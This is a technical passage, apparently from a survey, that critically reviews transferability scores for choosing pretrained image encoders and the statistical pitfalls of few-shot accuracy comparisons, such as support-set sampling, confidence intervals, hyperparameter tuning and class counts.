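where $\Sigma_f$ is the covariance of all the feature vectors and $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance that remains after replacing each vector with its class mean. With a single feature, this is the share of the variance that lies between classes. With many features, the inverse matrix prevents several copies of the same feature from counting more than once. For two classes, $H$ equals the share of the variation in the labels that the best linear function of the features explains. The score assumes that a linear classifier suits the task and that there are enough images to estimate both covariances.

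LogME, the logarithm of maximum evidence, also uses a linear model. For each class, it sets the label $y$ to 1 for images of that class and 0 for the rest, and models the labels as $y = Fw + \text{noise}$. The rows of $F$ are the feature vectors. The weights $w$ have a normal prior with variance $1/\alpha$, and the noise is normal with variance $1/\beta$. The score for one class is

$$\max_{\alpha,\beta}\;\frac1n\log\int p(w|\alpha)\,p(y|F,w,\beta)\,dw,$$

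and LogME is the average over classes. An encoder with many features can fit almost any labels with some choice of $w$, so the quality of the best fit is a poor guide. The integral averages over all plausible weights instead, which favours encoders whose features fit the labels without fine adjustment. Labels that are only ever 0 or 1 do not have normally distributed noise, but this assumption gives the integral an exact formula.

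Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability*, proposed the Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient (GBC), which measures how much the classes overlap. They reduce the features to their 64 main directions of variation and treat each class as a normal distribution with the same variance $\sigma_i^2$ in every direction. If the means of two classes are a distance $d$ apart, then

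$$D_{ij} = \frac{d^2}{4(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)} + 32\ln\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}{2\sigma_i\sigma_j}, \qquad \text{GBC} = -\sum_{i\ne j}e^{-D_{ij}}.$$

The first term of $D_{ij}$ is 16 divided by the pair's CDNV in the reduced features. GBC therefore shares a weakness with CDNV, which is that it counts scatter perpendicular to the line between two class means.

TransRate estimates how much information the features carry about the labels. SFDA projects the features into a space that separates the classes, gives more weight to hard examples to imitate fine-tuning, and measures how well a classifier fits. NCTI measures how close the target classes already are to neural collapse.

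Most of these scores are computed from pretrained features, which fine-tuning will change. When Nguyen and colleagues compared nine ImageNet networks on CIFAR-100, LEEP predicted accuracy well if they retrained only the final layer, but none of the measures they tried did so after full fine-tuning. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments on loss functions, encoders differed greatly under linear probes, but fine-tuning almost removed those differences. A score based on the fixed features would probably have placed those encoders far apart.

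### Weighted Kendall's tau

To test a score, researchers fine-tune all the encoders anyway and compare the two rankings. Kendall's tau does this pair by pair. Let $s_{ij}$ be +1 if the score and the fine-tuned accuracy put encoders $i$ and $j$ in the same order, and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Kendall's $\tau$ is the average of $s_{ij}$ over all pairs, so 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and random rankings average 0. The weighted version gives more weight to pairs that include an accurate encoder:

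$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i}+\frac{1}{r_j},$$

where $r_i$ is the encoder's rank by accuracy, starting at 1 for the best. With 11 encoders, swapping the best two in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers $\tau_w$ to 0.90, while swapping the worst two lowers it only to 0.99. Ordinary tau falls to 0.96 in both cases.

The weights matter a lot when the same few encoders nearly always perform best. Among 11 encoders, pairs that include the best one carry 40% of the total weight. A ranking that places the best two correctly and the other nine at random scores 0.60 on average.

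You et al. interpret a $\tau_w$ of 0.5 as a 75% chance that the encoder with the higher score is better. That conversion, $(\tau+1)/2$, is correct for ordinary tau but not for $\tau_w$, which gives some pairs more weight than others. Someone who will fine-tune only one encoder may care more about relative top-1 accuracy, which is the fine-tuned accuracy of the highest-scoring encoder divided by that of the most accurate one. Unlike tau, it hardly changes when two encoders with nearly equal accuracy swap places.

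### The same scores in different tests

Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME, the score they proposed, on ten ImageNet networks and nine datasets. Its lowest $\tau_w$ was about 0.5, most values were 0.7 or 0.8, and it did better than LEEP throughout. In a similar test by Pándy and colleagues, with nine networks and eight datasets, LogME averaged only 0.15, behind LEEP at 0.39 and their own score, GBC, at 0.47.

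In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022), Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues investigated such contradictions by varying the pool of encoders, the target dataset and the measure of agreement, which gave about 715,000 combinations. Small changes could reverse which of two scores performed better. In semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), GBC consistently beat the H-score on the Cityscapes dataset but always lost to it on ADE20K. Across all the combinations, LogME was best at choosing a pretraining dataset for segmentation, N-LEEP at choosing an architecture for image classification, and GBC at predicting which target tasks would suit a given encoder.

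This study is smaller than its number of combinations suggests, because its classification results rest on at most 171 fine-tuned networks, from 19 architectures and nine target datasets. But its finding that no score is best in every case has held up in later tests. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores on eight datasets. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) used 11 convolutional networks, and *Occam's model* (2025), by the same researchers, used vision transformers. The table gives average $\tau_w$.

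| Test | LEEP | N-LEEP | H-score | LogME | GBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pándy and colleagues, 8 datasets | 0.39 | – | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Singh and colleagues, 11 convolutional networks, 6 datasets | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Singh and colleagues, vision transformers, 7 datasets | – | −0.39 | – | −0.33 | – |
| Cai and colleagues, 8 datasets | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | −0.06 |

Results vary even more between datasets than the averages show. In Cai and colleagues' test, N-LEEP scored 0.79 on pets but −0.73 on aircraft, where choosing the encoder it ranked lowest would have worked better than choosing the one it ranked highest.

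*Occam's model* also proposes a score, INT, which adds up the average distances between images of different classes. It averaged 0.70 on the transformers but only 0.23 on larger versions of them. INT does not divide distance by spread, so multiplying every feature by ten would raise it tenfold without changing any nearest-class-mean prediction. Some of INT's success may therefore reflect which architectures produce large feature values.

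### A fixed order that beat every score

*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* examines the test that most papers on these scores have used, which has 11 networks pretrained on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues compared six published scores with a fixed order that ignores the target data: ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. The table gives $\tau_w$.

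| Dataset | Fixed order | LogME | N-LEEP | H-score | SFDA | TransRate | GBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Textures | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
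| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| *Average* | *0.91* | *0.57* | *0.55* | *0.55* | *0.45* | *0.20* | *0.01* |

The fixed order averaged 0.91, and only the H-score matched it on any dataset. The fixed order works because the networks rank in nearly the same order every time. ResNet-152 came first on eight of the ten datasets for which the paper shows rankings. LogME's average of 0.57 is slightly below the 0.60 expected from putting the two best networks at the top and ordering the rest at random.

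Singh and colleagues describe the order as a simple rule based on size and on alternating ResNets with DenseNets. But size alone would not produce this order. DenseNet-201 ranks above ResNet-101 with less than half as many weights, and Inception v3 ranks two places below ResNet-34 despite having more. They also show how the networks usually rank before presenting the order, and say that the order exploits that pattern. They probably chose the order with the results in mind.

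If so, 0.91 is not a fair estimate of what a user could have achieved in advance, and it does not show that a rule of thumb beats LogME on a new dataset. A fair comparison would derive the order from some datasets and test it on others. The criticism of the benchmark still holds, because even an order chosen with hindsight could fit all six datasets this well only if their rankings were nearly the same. When the best network hardly depends on the dataset, a benchmark cannot show whether a score picks the right network for each dataset.

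The researchers then removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, one at a time, leaving seven networks. Agreement fell for most scores, and with all four removed, it reached 0.6 only on textures and pets. They conclude that the scores fail when networks are of similar size. But the remaining seven still range from MobileNet to ResNet-50, which has about seven times as many weights. Results also become noisier with fewer networks. The ordinary tau of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.23 with 11 networks and 0.32 with seven. The paper does not report how the fixed order did on the smaller set.

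A third test compared gaps in score between encoders with gaps in accuracy. A user might accept a larger, slower encoder for a gain of 5 points of accuracy but not for half a point, so the size of the score gap should indicate the size of the accuracy gap. For most scores and datasets, the two gaps were only weakly correlated. On pets, a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of either 0.5 or 2.5 points.

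Singh and colleagues recommend benchmarks that use one network per family, networks of similar size, and datasets on which different networks perform best. Luo and colleagues' comparison meets the last condition, since CLIP outperforms DINOv2-base on aircraft but trails it by 20 points on fungi.

Cai and colleagues provide fairer evidence that general knowledge about encoders can compete with scores. They trained a ranking model on 1.62 million published results, using information such as each encoder's name, size and architecture family. The model processed no target images, but it averaged a $\tau_w$ of 0.37 on the eight datasets in their comparison, above all the scores in the table of tests. On the four datasets they treat as unseen, it averaged 0.30, compared with −0.11 for LogME and 0.40 for LFC, another feature-based score.

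### What few labels do to a score

Nearly all these tests calculated the scores from full training sets. With only a few labelled images, each score fails in its own way.

The H-score may not depend on the encoder when there are no more images than features. A linear function of the features can then usually fit any labels exactly, and $\Sigma_f$ has no inverse. With the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute, $H$ takes its maximum value of $C-1$ for $C$ classes. This explains why Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the H-score and accuracy in 11 of their 23 settings. All 11 used a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, and target sets of 120 to 360 images. On similarly small sets, a ResNet-20 with 64 features gave correlations of 0.74 to 0.90.

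Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, trace the H-score's poor results to these covariance estimates. Their remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction. *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) gives the resulting score as

$$H_\alpha = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_\alpha^{-1}(1-\alpha)\Sigma_b\big),$$

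where $\alpha$, which a standard formula sets from the data, is the weight of the simpler matrix. Shrinkage raised correlations by as much as 0.80.

LEEP estimates $\hat P(y|z)$ and measures the fit on the same images, so it behaves more like training error than error on new images, as *PACTran* (2022) points out. Suppose a network with 1,000 pretraining classes confidently assigns each of 25 labelled images to a different pretraining class. Each of those 25 classes then matches only one target class, so LEEP takes its best possible value of 0, even if the labels are random.

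GBC needs at least two images per class to estimate any variance. Bendou and colleagues showed that with only a few images per class, the estimated class means lie too far apart on average. This makes the classes appear to overlap less than they do. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 images, which vary in at most 24 directions, fewer than the 64 GBC normally uses. Pándy and colleagues call the score robust to small classes because its success on a dataset was unrelated to the number of images per class. Their smallest dataset had about 29 images per class, so this finding does not extend to five images per class.

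Scores also depend on which classes the task contains. Suppose an encoder has an overlap of 0.5 for one pair among 20 classes and 0.001 for every other pair. Five classes drawn at random include both confusable classes once in 19 draws on average. The total overlap is about 0.51 in those draws and 0.01 in the others. A second encoder with an overlap of 0.002 for every pair would have a higher total overlap than the first in 18 draws out of 19, although its total over all 20 classes is much lower.

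Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, measured how much rankings depend on the sample of target images. Their 13 candidates were all ResNet-18s, one pretrained on ImageNet and 12 each pretrained on a different medical image dataset. They calculated seven scores on eight of the medical datasets, leaving out the candidate pretrained on the target. For each target, they drew five subsets at each size, from 5% to 75% of the training images, keeping the class proportions the same.

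Rankings varied most on the smallest subsets, such as the 5% subsets of breast ultrasound, which had only 27 images each. LogME ranked the network pretrained on blood cells first in four of the five draws and last in the fifth. LEEP was the steadiest score on small datasets, but its ranking of one network still ranged from first to fifth. H-score rankings were the least stable. All the breast subsets had fewer images than the 512 features ResNet-18 produces, so H-score could hardly distinguish between encoders there. SFDA sometimes gave every network the same score, and N-LEEP sometimes failed because it could not estimate the covariances of its mixture.

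None of the seven scores agreed well with the fine-tuned rankings, even when calculated from all the training images. Claßen and colleagues attribute this to the medical domain. Another likely reason is that the fine-tuned rankings were too unstable for any score to match closely. They changed with the training subset and the measure of success. On breast ultrasound, the network pretrained on colon tissue came second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random positive case above a random negative one. It tied with three other networks for second place, and each classified four fewer of the 156 test images correctly than the first-placed network.

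The simple default of always choosing the ImageNet network did rather well when data were scarce. It was the best candidate in 11 of 16 runs when fine-tuning on 5% of the data, according to the paper's accuracy figures, and on four of the eight targets when using all the data.

### Comparing scores between datasets

Mehra and colleagues point out that a LogME of 1 on CIFAR-100 cannot be judged good or bad without knowing how other encoders score on the same data. One reason is that the scale depends on the number of classes. The table gives each score's value for features that carry no information about the class, assuming equally large classes and many images, and for features that separate the classes perfectly.

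| Score | No information, 2 classes | No information, 100 classes | Perfect separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEEP | −0.69 | −4.61 | 0 |
| H-score | 0 | 0 | 1 for 2 classes, 99 for 100 |
| LogME | −1.07 | 0.88 | no upper limit |
| GBC | −2 | −9,900 | 0 |

LogME rises with the number of classes even for useless features, because most of the one-hot labels are then 0 and easy to predict. Kaichao You and colleagues calculated LogME for four self-supervised encoders on 100 types of aircraft. The scores ranged from 0.934 to 0.950, barely above the value for useless features, while fine-tuned accuracy ranged from 82% to 88%.

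The number of classes can also make a score look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between LEEP and accuracy over CIFAR-100 tasks with 2 to 100 classes. Adding classes lowers both LEEP and accuracy, so the two would correlate even if LEEP reflected only the number of classes. When every task had five classes with 50 images each, the correlations fell to between 0.40 and 0.80, though the smaller samples probably account for part of that drop. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that comparisons across tasks with different numbers of classes misrepresented LEEP as a leading measure, and they recommend using relative rather than raw accuracy to compare target tasks.

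Keeping the number of classes fixed does not solve the problem. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) calculated GBC's overlap on five two-class datasets of chest X-rays, and the values spanned about eight orders of magnitude. Such a wide range can easily occur because the formula contains an exponential. For two classes with equal spread, lowering the CDNV from 16 to 0.8 reduces the overlap from 0.37 to 0.000000002.

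*Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a correction to the H-score that divides it by the score of the best possible features for the target task, giving a number between 0 and 1. Finding those features requires training a network on the target task, which transferability scores are meant to make unnecessary.

### A benchmark of 3D medical encoders

In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 21 pretrained encoders and two untrained ones on 14 tasks with MRI and CT scans. Nine tasks were segmentation, such as outlining a stroke lesion, and seven different encoders came first on at least one of them. The other five involved predicting a single class or number for each scan, such as the type of tumour or the patient's age. No encoder was in the top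 three on every task. One of the untrained networks came second at estimating age from brain scans, and a score that only ranks encoders does not show when pretraining adds so little.

The established scores did poorly. On the five whole-scan tasks, LogME's average tau was 0.05, or 0.11 when averaged over four layers. The H-score, GBC and N-LEEP all had slightly negative averages. On four segmentation tasks, LogME, GBC and the H-score all had negative averages.

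Tang and colleagues' own method, InsightRank, compares encoders two at a time and ranks them by their wins and losses. For segmentation, the statistic it compares depends on the two encoders' architectures. Between two convolutional networks, the one whose features give higher nearest-class-mean accuracy wins. Between two transformers, the one with smaller feature values wins. Between a convolutional network and a transformer, the one with the smaller margin between classes wins, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers chose these rules because they worked during development, so the rules may not work for other encoders.

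InsightRank's average tau was 0.43 for segmentation and 0.35 for the whole-scan tasks. Its three highest-ranked encoders included the best one on four of the nine segmentation tasks, which random choice would match or beat only about 2% of the time. On average, the best of the three was only 0.24 points below the overall winner on the Dice measure, which runs from 0 to 100 and compares the predicted outline with the true one. On the five whole-scan tasks, the top three never included the winner. This is no better than chance, but five tasks are too few to show that it is worse, since three encoders picked at random would also miss all five winners about half the time. InsightRank also had an advantage on these tasks, because the researchers had used all five to develop its rules.

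The study also tests a fair version of a fixed order, ranking encoders for each task by their results on other tasks. On four segmentation tasks not used to develop the rules, this ranking had a tau of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for InsightRank. But the best encoder in its top three scored 1.13 Dice points below the best encoder overall, compared with 0.16 for InsightRank and 1.75 for three encoders chosen at random. These differences are provisional because two of the four tasks have unresolved problems with their labels.

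The saving in computing time is clearer. Across seven segmentation tasks, extracting features from all 23 encoders and fine-tuning the three chosen ones took 258 hours, not counting the time spent calculating the statistics. Fine-tuning all 23 took 1,820 hours.

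## Errors in comparing few-shot accuracies

Researchers judge a transferability score against measured accuracies, which can also be wrong. A few-shot accuracy depends on which images happened to have labels, which settings the experimenter tried, how many classes the task had and how the experimenter adapted the encoder. Any of these can change the accuracy by more than switching between two good encoders would.

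### Which images get labels

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2-small on one-shot tasks drawn from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, and accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80% depending on the draw. That range is a 95% interval for a single task, so the standard deviation between draws must be about 8 points. Yet many papers test on three draws or fewer. If two equally good encoders were each tested on three separate draws, their average accuracies would differ by more than 12 points by chance in about one comparison in 20. With 600 draws each, the corresponding gap is 0.9 points.

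Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the best and worst images to label. For each 5-way task they set aside 400 candidate images per class for the support set and 200 for testing. To find the worst, they started with a random labelled image of each class, tried all 400 candidates for one class, kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy and moved on to the next class. In one task, accuracy was 73.5% with the first snail image they tried and 53.8% with the worst. Switching to the worst red pepper image as well lowered accuracy to 37%, and after one pass through all five classes it was 2.9%.

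The table gives their results, in per cent, for prototypical networks, which are encoders trained on few-shot tasks with the nearest-class-mean rule. Guessing would score 20%.

| Benchmark | Labelled images per class | Worst found | Random draws | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 5.1 | 63.8 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 18.3 | 80.1 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-FS | 10 | 27.3 | 83.0 | 91.4 |
| mini-ImageNet | 1 | 4.7 | 53.4 | 76.5 |
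| mini-ImageNet | 5 | 9.5 | 70.6 | 85.3 |
| mini-ImageNet | 10 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 87.3 |

Accuracy can fall below chance when the labelled images are atypical of their classes. If the labelled heron looks like a crane and the labelled crane looks like a heron, the classifier swaps the two names.

A one-shot task with 400 candidates per class has about 10 trillion possible support sets, so the worst one doesn't show how often a random draw fails. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such sets are uncommon. But mislabelled or unusual images don't fully explain them, since the search also found ten different images per class that together did worse than guessing on mini-ImageNet. The features weren't poor either. On one task where the worst one-shot accuracy was 2.9%, a linear classifier trained on all 400 images per class scored 94.3%.

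They also trained encoders on the worst support sets instead of random ones. For one method, this raised the worst one-shot accuracy on the training classes from 9.7% to 93.5%, and those classes formed tighter clusters that were further apart. But the worst accuracy on new classes stayed at about 5%, which is further evidence that tightening the training classes does not necessarily tighten new ones.

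Averaging accuracy over hundreds of draws makes a comparison between encoders reliable, but someone with a single real task gets only one draw and needs to know the spread as well as the average.

### What a confidence interval covers

Drawing more support sets does not reduce the error that comes from using a finite set of test images. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), a study of signals from optical-fibre sensors, reports the errors from these two sources separately. Over 20 draws of the labelled images, accuracy averaged 96.81%, with a 95% interval for that average of 96.61% to 97.00%. The interval that reflects the finite number of test images (720) was much wider, from 95.25% to 97.86%.

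*Oops, I Sampled It Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual few-shot interval leaves out most of this second error. Researchers draw $T$ random tasks, calculate the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their accuracies and report the average plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but they share images. The test set of DTD, a texture dataset, has 840 images, so if 600 tasks use 100 images each, the average image appears about 71 times. Drawing more tasks would shrink the interval towards zero without adding any new images. The interval therefore measures how much the average would change if someone reran the sampler on the same images, not how much it would change with new images from the same source.

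To include that uncertainty, Lafargue and colleagues drew tasks without reusing images, stopping when none were left. This gives only about eight tasks for DTD. The table shows accuracies in per cent, with 95% intervals, for logistic regression on CLIP's features.

| Dataset | Test images | 600 tasks, images reused | No image reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 840 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 84.0 ± 4.5 |
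| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.8 ± 0.9 | 69.9 ± 5.6 |
| Birds | 1,770 | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 97.2 ± 1.9 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.9 ± 0.9 | 74.8 ± 1.9 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 83.0 ± 0.9 | 77.0 ± 0.9 |
| Common objects (MSCOCO) | 151,545 | 72.3 ± 0.8 | 68.0 ± 0.6 |
| Doodles | 7,710,295 | 75.8 ± 0.7 | 75.5 ± 0.4 |

Over all datasets and methods, the intervals without reuse were on average 3.8 times as wide as the usual ones. (The paper's text swaps the two kinds, but its detailed results are clear.) On the largest datasets, the usual interval is wider because 600 tasks use only a small part of the images.

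However, the wide intervals overstate the uncertainty of the usual average. Overlapping tasks use each image in many combinations, so their average is steadier than the average of eight separate tasks. The right width for a small dataset is somewhere between the narrow and wide intervals. Tasks that share no images can also still share classes. DTD's 840 test images come from seven classes, so any two 5-way tasks share at least three classes. Even the wider interval therefore reflects how accuracy varies across new images of those textures more than how it varies across new kinds of texture.

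On traffic signs, accuracy fell by 6 points, far more than either interval can explain. The stopping rule is a likely cause. The sampler continues as long as five classes have enough unused images, so the largest classes supply most of the later tasks. The study's most striking result also concerns traffic signs. Under the usual method, a fine-tuned DINO was significantly better than CLIP with nearest class means, while in a test without reused images, the result was the opposite. Lafargue and colleagues attribute this reversal to the difference between one dataset and the population it came from, but the changed mix of classes could also explain it.

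### Testing encoders on the same tasks

A paired comparison runs both encoders on identical tasks and analyses the difference on each one. Suppose encoder A scores 60%, 75% and 90% on three tasks, and encoder B scores 57%, 73% and 86%. Each encoder's accuracies scatter by about 15 points, so the 3-point gap between the averages looks like noise. But the differences on the three tasks are 3, 2 and 4 points, with a standard deviation of only 1. In general,

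$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B),$$

so pairing helps whenever a task that is hard for one encoder tends to be hard for the other. In one comparison on traffic signs, Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675. If both accuracies vary equally, pairing then makes the interval for the difference 43% narrower. Without pairing, the same precision would take three times as many tasks.

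When no image was reused, pairing raised the number of conclusive comparisons from 57 to 94 out of 135. Part of that increase comes from the strict rule used without pairing, which counts two methods as different only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. For intervals of equal width, this rule requires a gap 1.4 times as large as a direct test of the difference does. The paired test also did not confirm 12 of the 114 differences that were significant under the usual intervals.

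When images cannot be reused across tasks, the number of query images matters too, because larger query sets leave fewer tasks. The usual 15 per class was too many. Confidence intervals were narrowest with one query image per class at one shot, about five at five shots and about seven at ten shots.

Even a paired test can mislead if it uses too few tasks. Luo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes compact changes to the encoder's weights, and found no significant difference on six of ten datasets. They report 600 tasks per dataset, but their p-values and effect sizes are consistent with about 50. On textures, LoRA's accuracy was 1.07 points higher (p = 0.056). The same gap over 600 tasks would be highly significant, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

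### Settings tuned on images nobody would have

Before fine-tuning, the experimenter must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of passes over the labelled images and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Luo and colleagues found that across ten one-shot EuroSAT tasks with the same classes, the best number of passes ranged from 15 to 40. The best learning rate varied 25-fold for the encoder and 20-fold for the new final layer. Across datasets, the best average number of passes ranged from 10 for human actions to 50 for plant diseases.

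A likely reason is that tasks differ in how much the encoder needs to change. Large updates help when the pretrained features suit the new classes poorly and hurt when the features already suit them well. With so few images, replacing one can also change the direction of the updates.

A change in the best setting matters only if accuracy is sensitive to the setting. Across nine settings, mean accuracy over 50 one-shot tasks ranged from 42.5% to 71.0% on EuroSAT, but from 60.5% to 61.9% on aircraft, so which setting ranks first on aircraft may be largely luck.

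Researchers normally choose settings with a validation set, extra labelled images kept apart from training and testing, but people use few-shot learning because they lack such images. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2023) reports that several well-known methods for adapting CLIP were apparently tuned on a large validation set or even the test set. When such methods were tuned on one dataset and applied to another, they did up to 21% worse than a simple linear probe. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) also reports that many of the methods it compares were tuned on ImageNet's test set.

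Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, measured how much a method can benefit from its validation set. Their method combines features from several layers of CLIP. On EuroSAT, it learned from four labelled images per class, while its validation set had 540 images per class. The table shows its gain, in points, over a baseline that uses only CLIP's final features.

| Validation images per class | CLIP, transformer version | CLIP, ResNet-50 version |
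|---|---|---|
| 540 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

With one validation image per class, the search chose the baseline itself in 19 of 20 cases.

Someone with validation images could train on them instead, so a fair comparison counts them as shots. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues counted them this way for four methods that used one training image and one validation image per class. Those methods had average accuracies of 63.3% to 64.7% over 11 datasets, while a linear probe trained on both images scored 64.9%. With 16 training and four validation images, the four methods scored 75.1% to 77.1% and the probe 75.0%, so setting images aside for validation helped only when there were more labels.

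The danger is smaller when a method has few settings to tune. Bensaid and colleagues used a probe with two settings and kept them the same for all datasets and numbers of shots. Choosing those settings with as many validation images per class as training images, instead of the full validation sets, changed each average by at most 0.3 points.

Other linear probes involve choosing among many classifiers. *MIM-Refiner* (2024) describes the standard procedure for DINOv2, which trains a classifier for each combination of 13 learning rates, two choices of layers and two choices of features, or 52 in total. If 52 equally good classifiers had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would look 2.3 points better than it was. Classifiers tested on the same images share most of their errors, so the real effect is smaller.

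Cross-validation on the support set needs no extra images, but it is impossible with one image per class. With five images per class and five folds, each model trains on only four images per class, so the chosen settings may not be the best for five. Luo and colleagues found that settings chosen by cross-validation did worse than a dataset's average best settings, especially at few shots. In language tasks, *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that settings chosen this way from 32 examples were no better than randomly chosen ones. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) reports more encouraging results, with performance mostly within 10% of what a large validation set gives. A 10% loss may be acceptable to a user, but it would exceed most differences between encoders.

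### Averaging over settings

Luo and colleagues avoid choosing a single setting. FEWTRANS, the benchmark they built for their comparison of ten encoders, uses a "hyperparameter ensemble" that works as follows:

1. Find the settings with the best average accuracy on a separate dataset.
2. Build a grid around them. If the best learning rate was 0.00001, the grid also includes one five times larger and one five times smaller. If the best number of passes was 20, the grid has 10, 20 and 30.
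3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the encoder with every combination, 27 in all for an image-only encoder with two learning rates.
4. Average the copies' scores for each class and predict the class with the highest average.

They tested the idea with DINOv2-small on 50 one-shot tasks from each of two datasets, using the nine settings mentioned earlier. Accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Worst setting | Average of nine | Best setting | Ensemble over learning rates | Also over passes |
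|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| Aircraft | 60.5 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 63.3 |

On EuroSAT, the ensemble nearly matched the best of the nine settings, even though three of them scored below 46%. On aircraft, it beat all nine, because combining classifiers can cancel some of their errors. The ensemble's accuracy therefore does not estimate what one well-tuned network would achieve, and a user would have to run all 27 copies to get that accuracy.

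Averaging the scores can also cause errors, because a setting that produces large scores gets more influence whether or not it is accurate. If two copies favour "heron" by 1 unit each and a third favours "crane" by 5, the ensemble predicts "crane".

Luo and colleagues argue that the ensemble also penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings. The correlation between sensitivity and the accuracy lost relative to the best setting was 0.38, so sensitivity explains only about 14% of the variation in that loss. Accuracy did stay stable when they spaced the grid by factors of 3, 5 or 10. They describe the grid as having nine settings in one part of the paper and 27 in another. They use 15 for methods with one learning rate, but a strict comparison would give every method the same number of settings.

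### The number of classes

Accuracies from tasks with different numbers of classes are not comparable, because guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer. A common correction rescales accuracy $a$ on $C$ equally common classes so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

$$a_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{a-1/C}{1-1/C}.$$

An accuracy of 70% becomes $(0.70-0.50)/0.50=0.40$ with two classes and $(0.70-0.067)/0.933=0.68$ with 15.

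Correcting for guessing still leaves accuracy dependent on the number of classes as well as the quality of the features, because each added class brings more chances for confusion. Suppose all classes are equally far apart, have known means, and are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction. Features that reach 70% accuracy on 15 such classes would reach 95% on any two of them. Their corrected accuracy would be 0.68 on all 15 classes and 0.90 on any two.

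Features that separate every pair of classes with only 70% accuracy would score about 20% on all 15 classes, or 0.14 after correction. The two 70% results therefore come from features that differ greatly in how well they separate their classes, and the corrected values of 0.40 and 0.68 are a poor measure of that difference. Real classes are also unevenly spaced, so results depend on which classes the task includes as well as how many.

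Most EuroSAT tasks in FEWTRANS are easier to get right by guessing because they have fewer classes. If tasks are equally likely to have any number of classes from two to six, guessing scores 29% on average, compared with 17% for two to 15 classes. Comparing encoders on the same tasks avoids this problem. Comparisons between datasets need at least the same number of classes and shots, and even then the accuracies depend on how easily the classes are confused.

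### Unequal classes, easy datasets and averages

If 90 of 100 test leaves are healthy, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is 90% accurate, but its accuracy averaged over the two classes is 50%. *Pretraining Reusable Inference Across Views with Synthetic Task Priors* (2026) reports macro-averaged F1 for this reason. The F1 for each class combines the share of that class's images that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. The "healthy" classifier's F1, averaged over the two classes, is 0.47.

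Unequal numbers of labelled images bias the nearest-class-mean rule, just as unequal spreads do. In the earlier example with 512 directions and equal spreads, suppose class A has one labelled image and class B has ten. An image of A has an expected squared distance of 1,024 to A's estimated mean but 579 to B's, because averaging ten images removes most of the error in B's mean. The classifier therefore assigns nearly every image of A to B. The bias is smaller with real features, but tests with equal shots cannot detect it. FEWTRANS draws unequal numbers of labelled images, so its tests include this bias.

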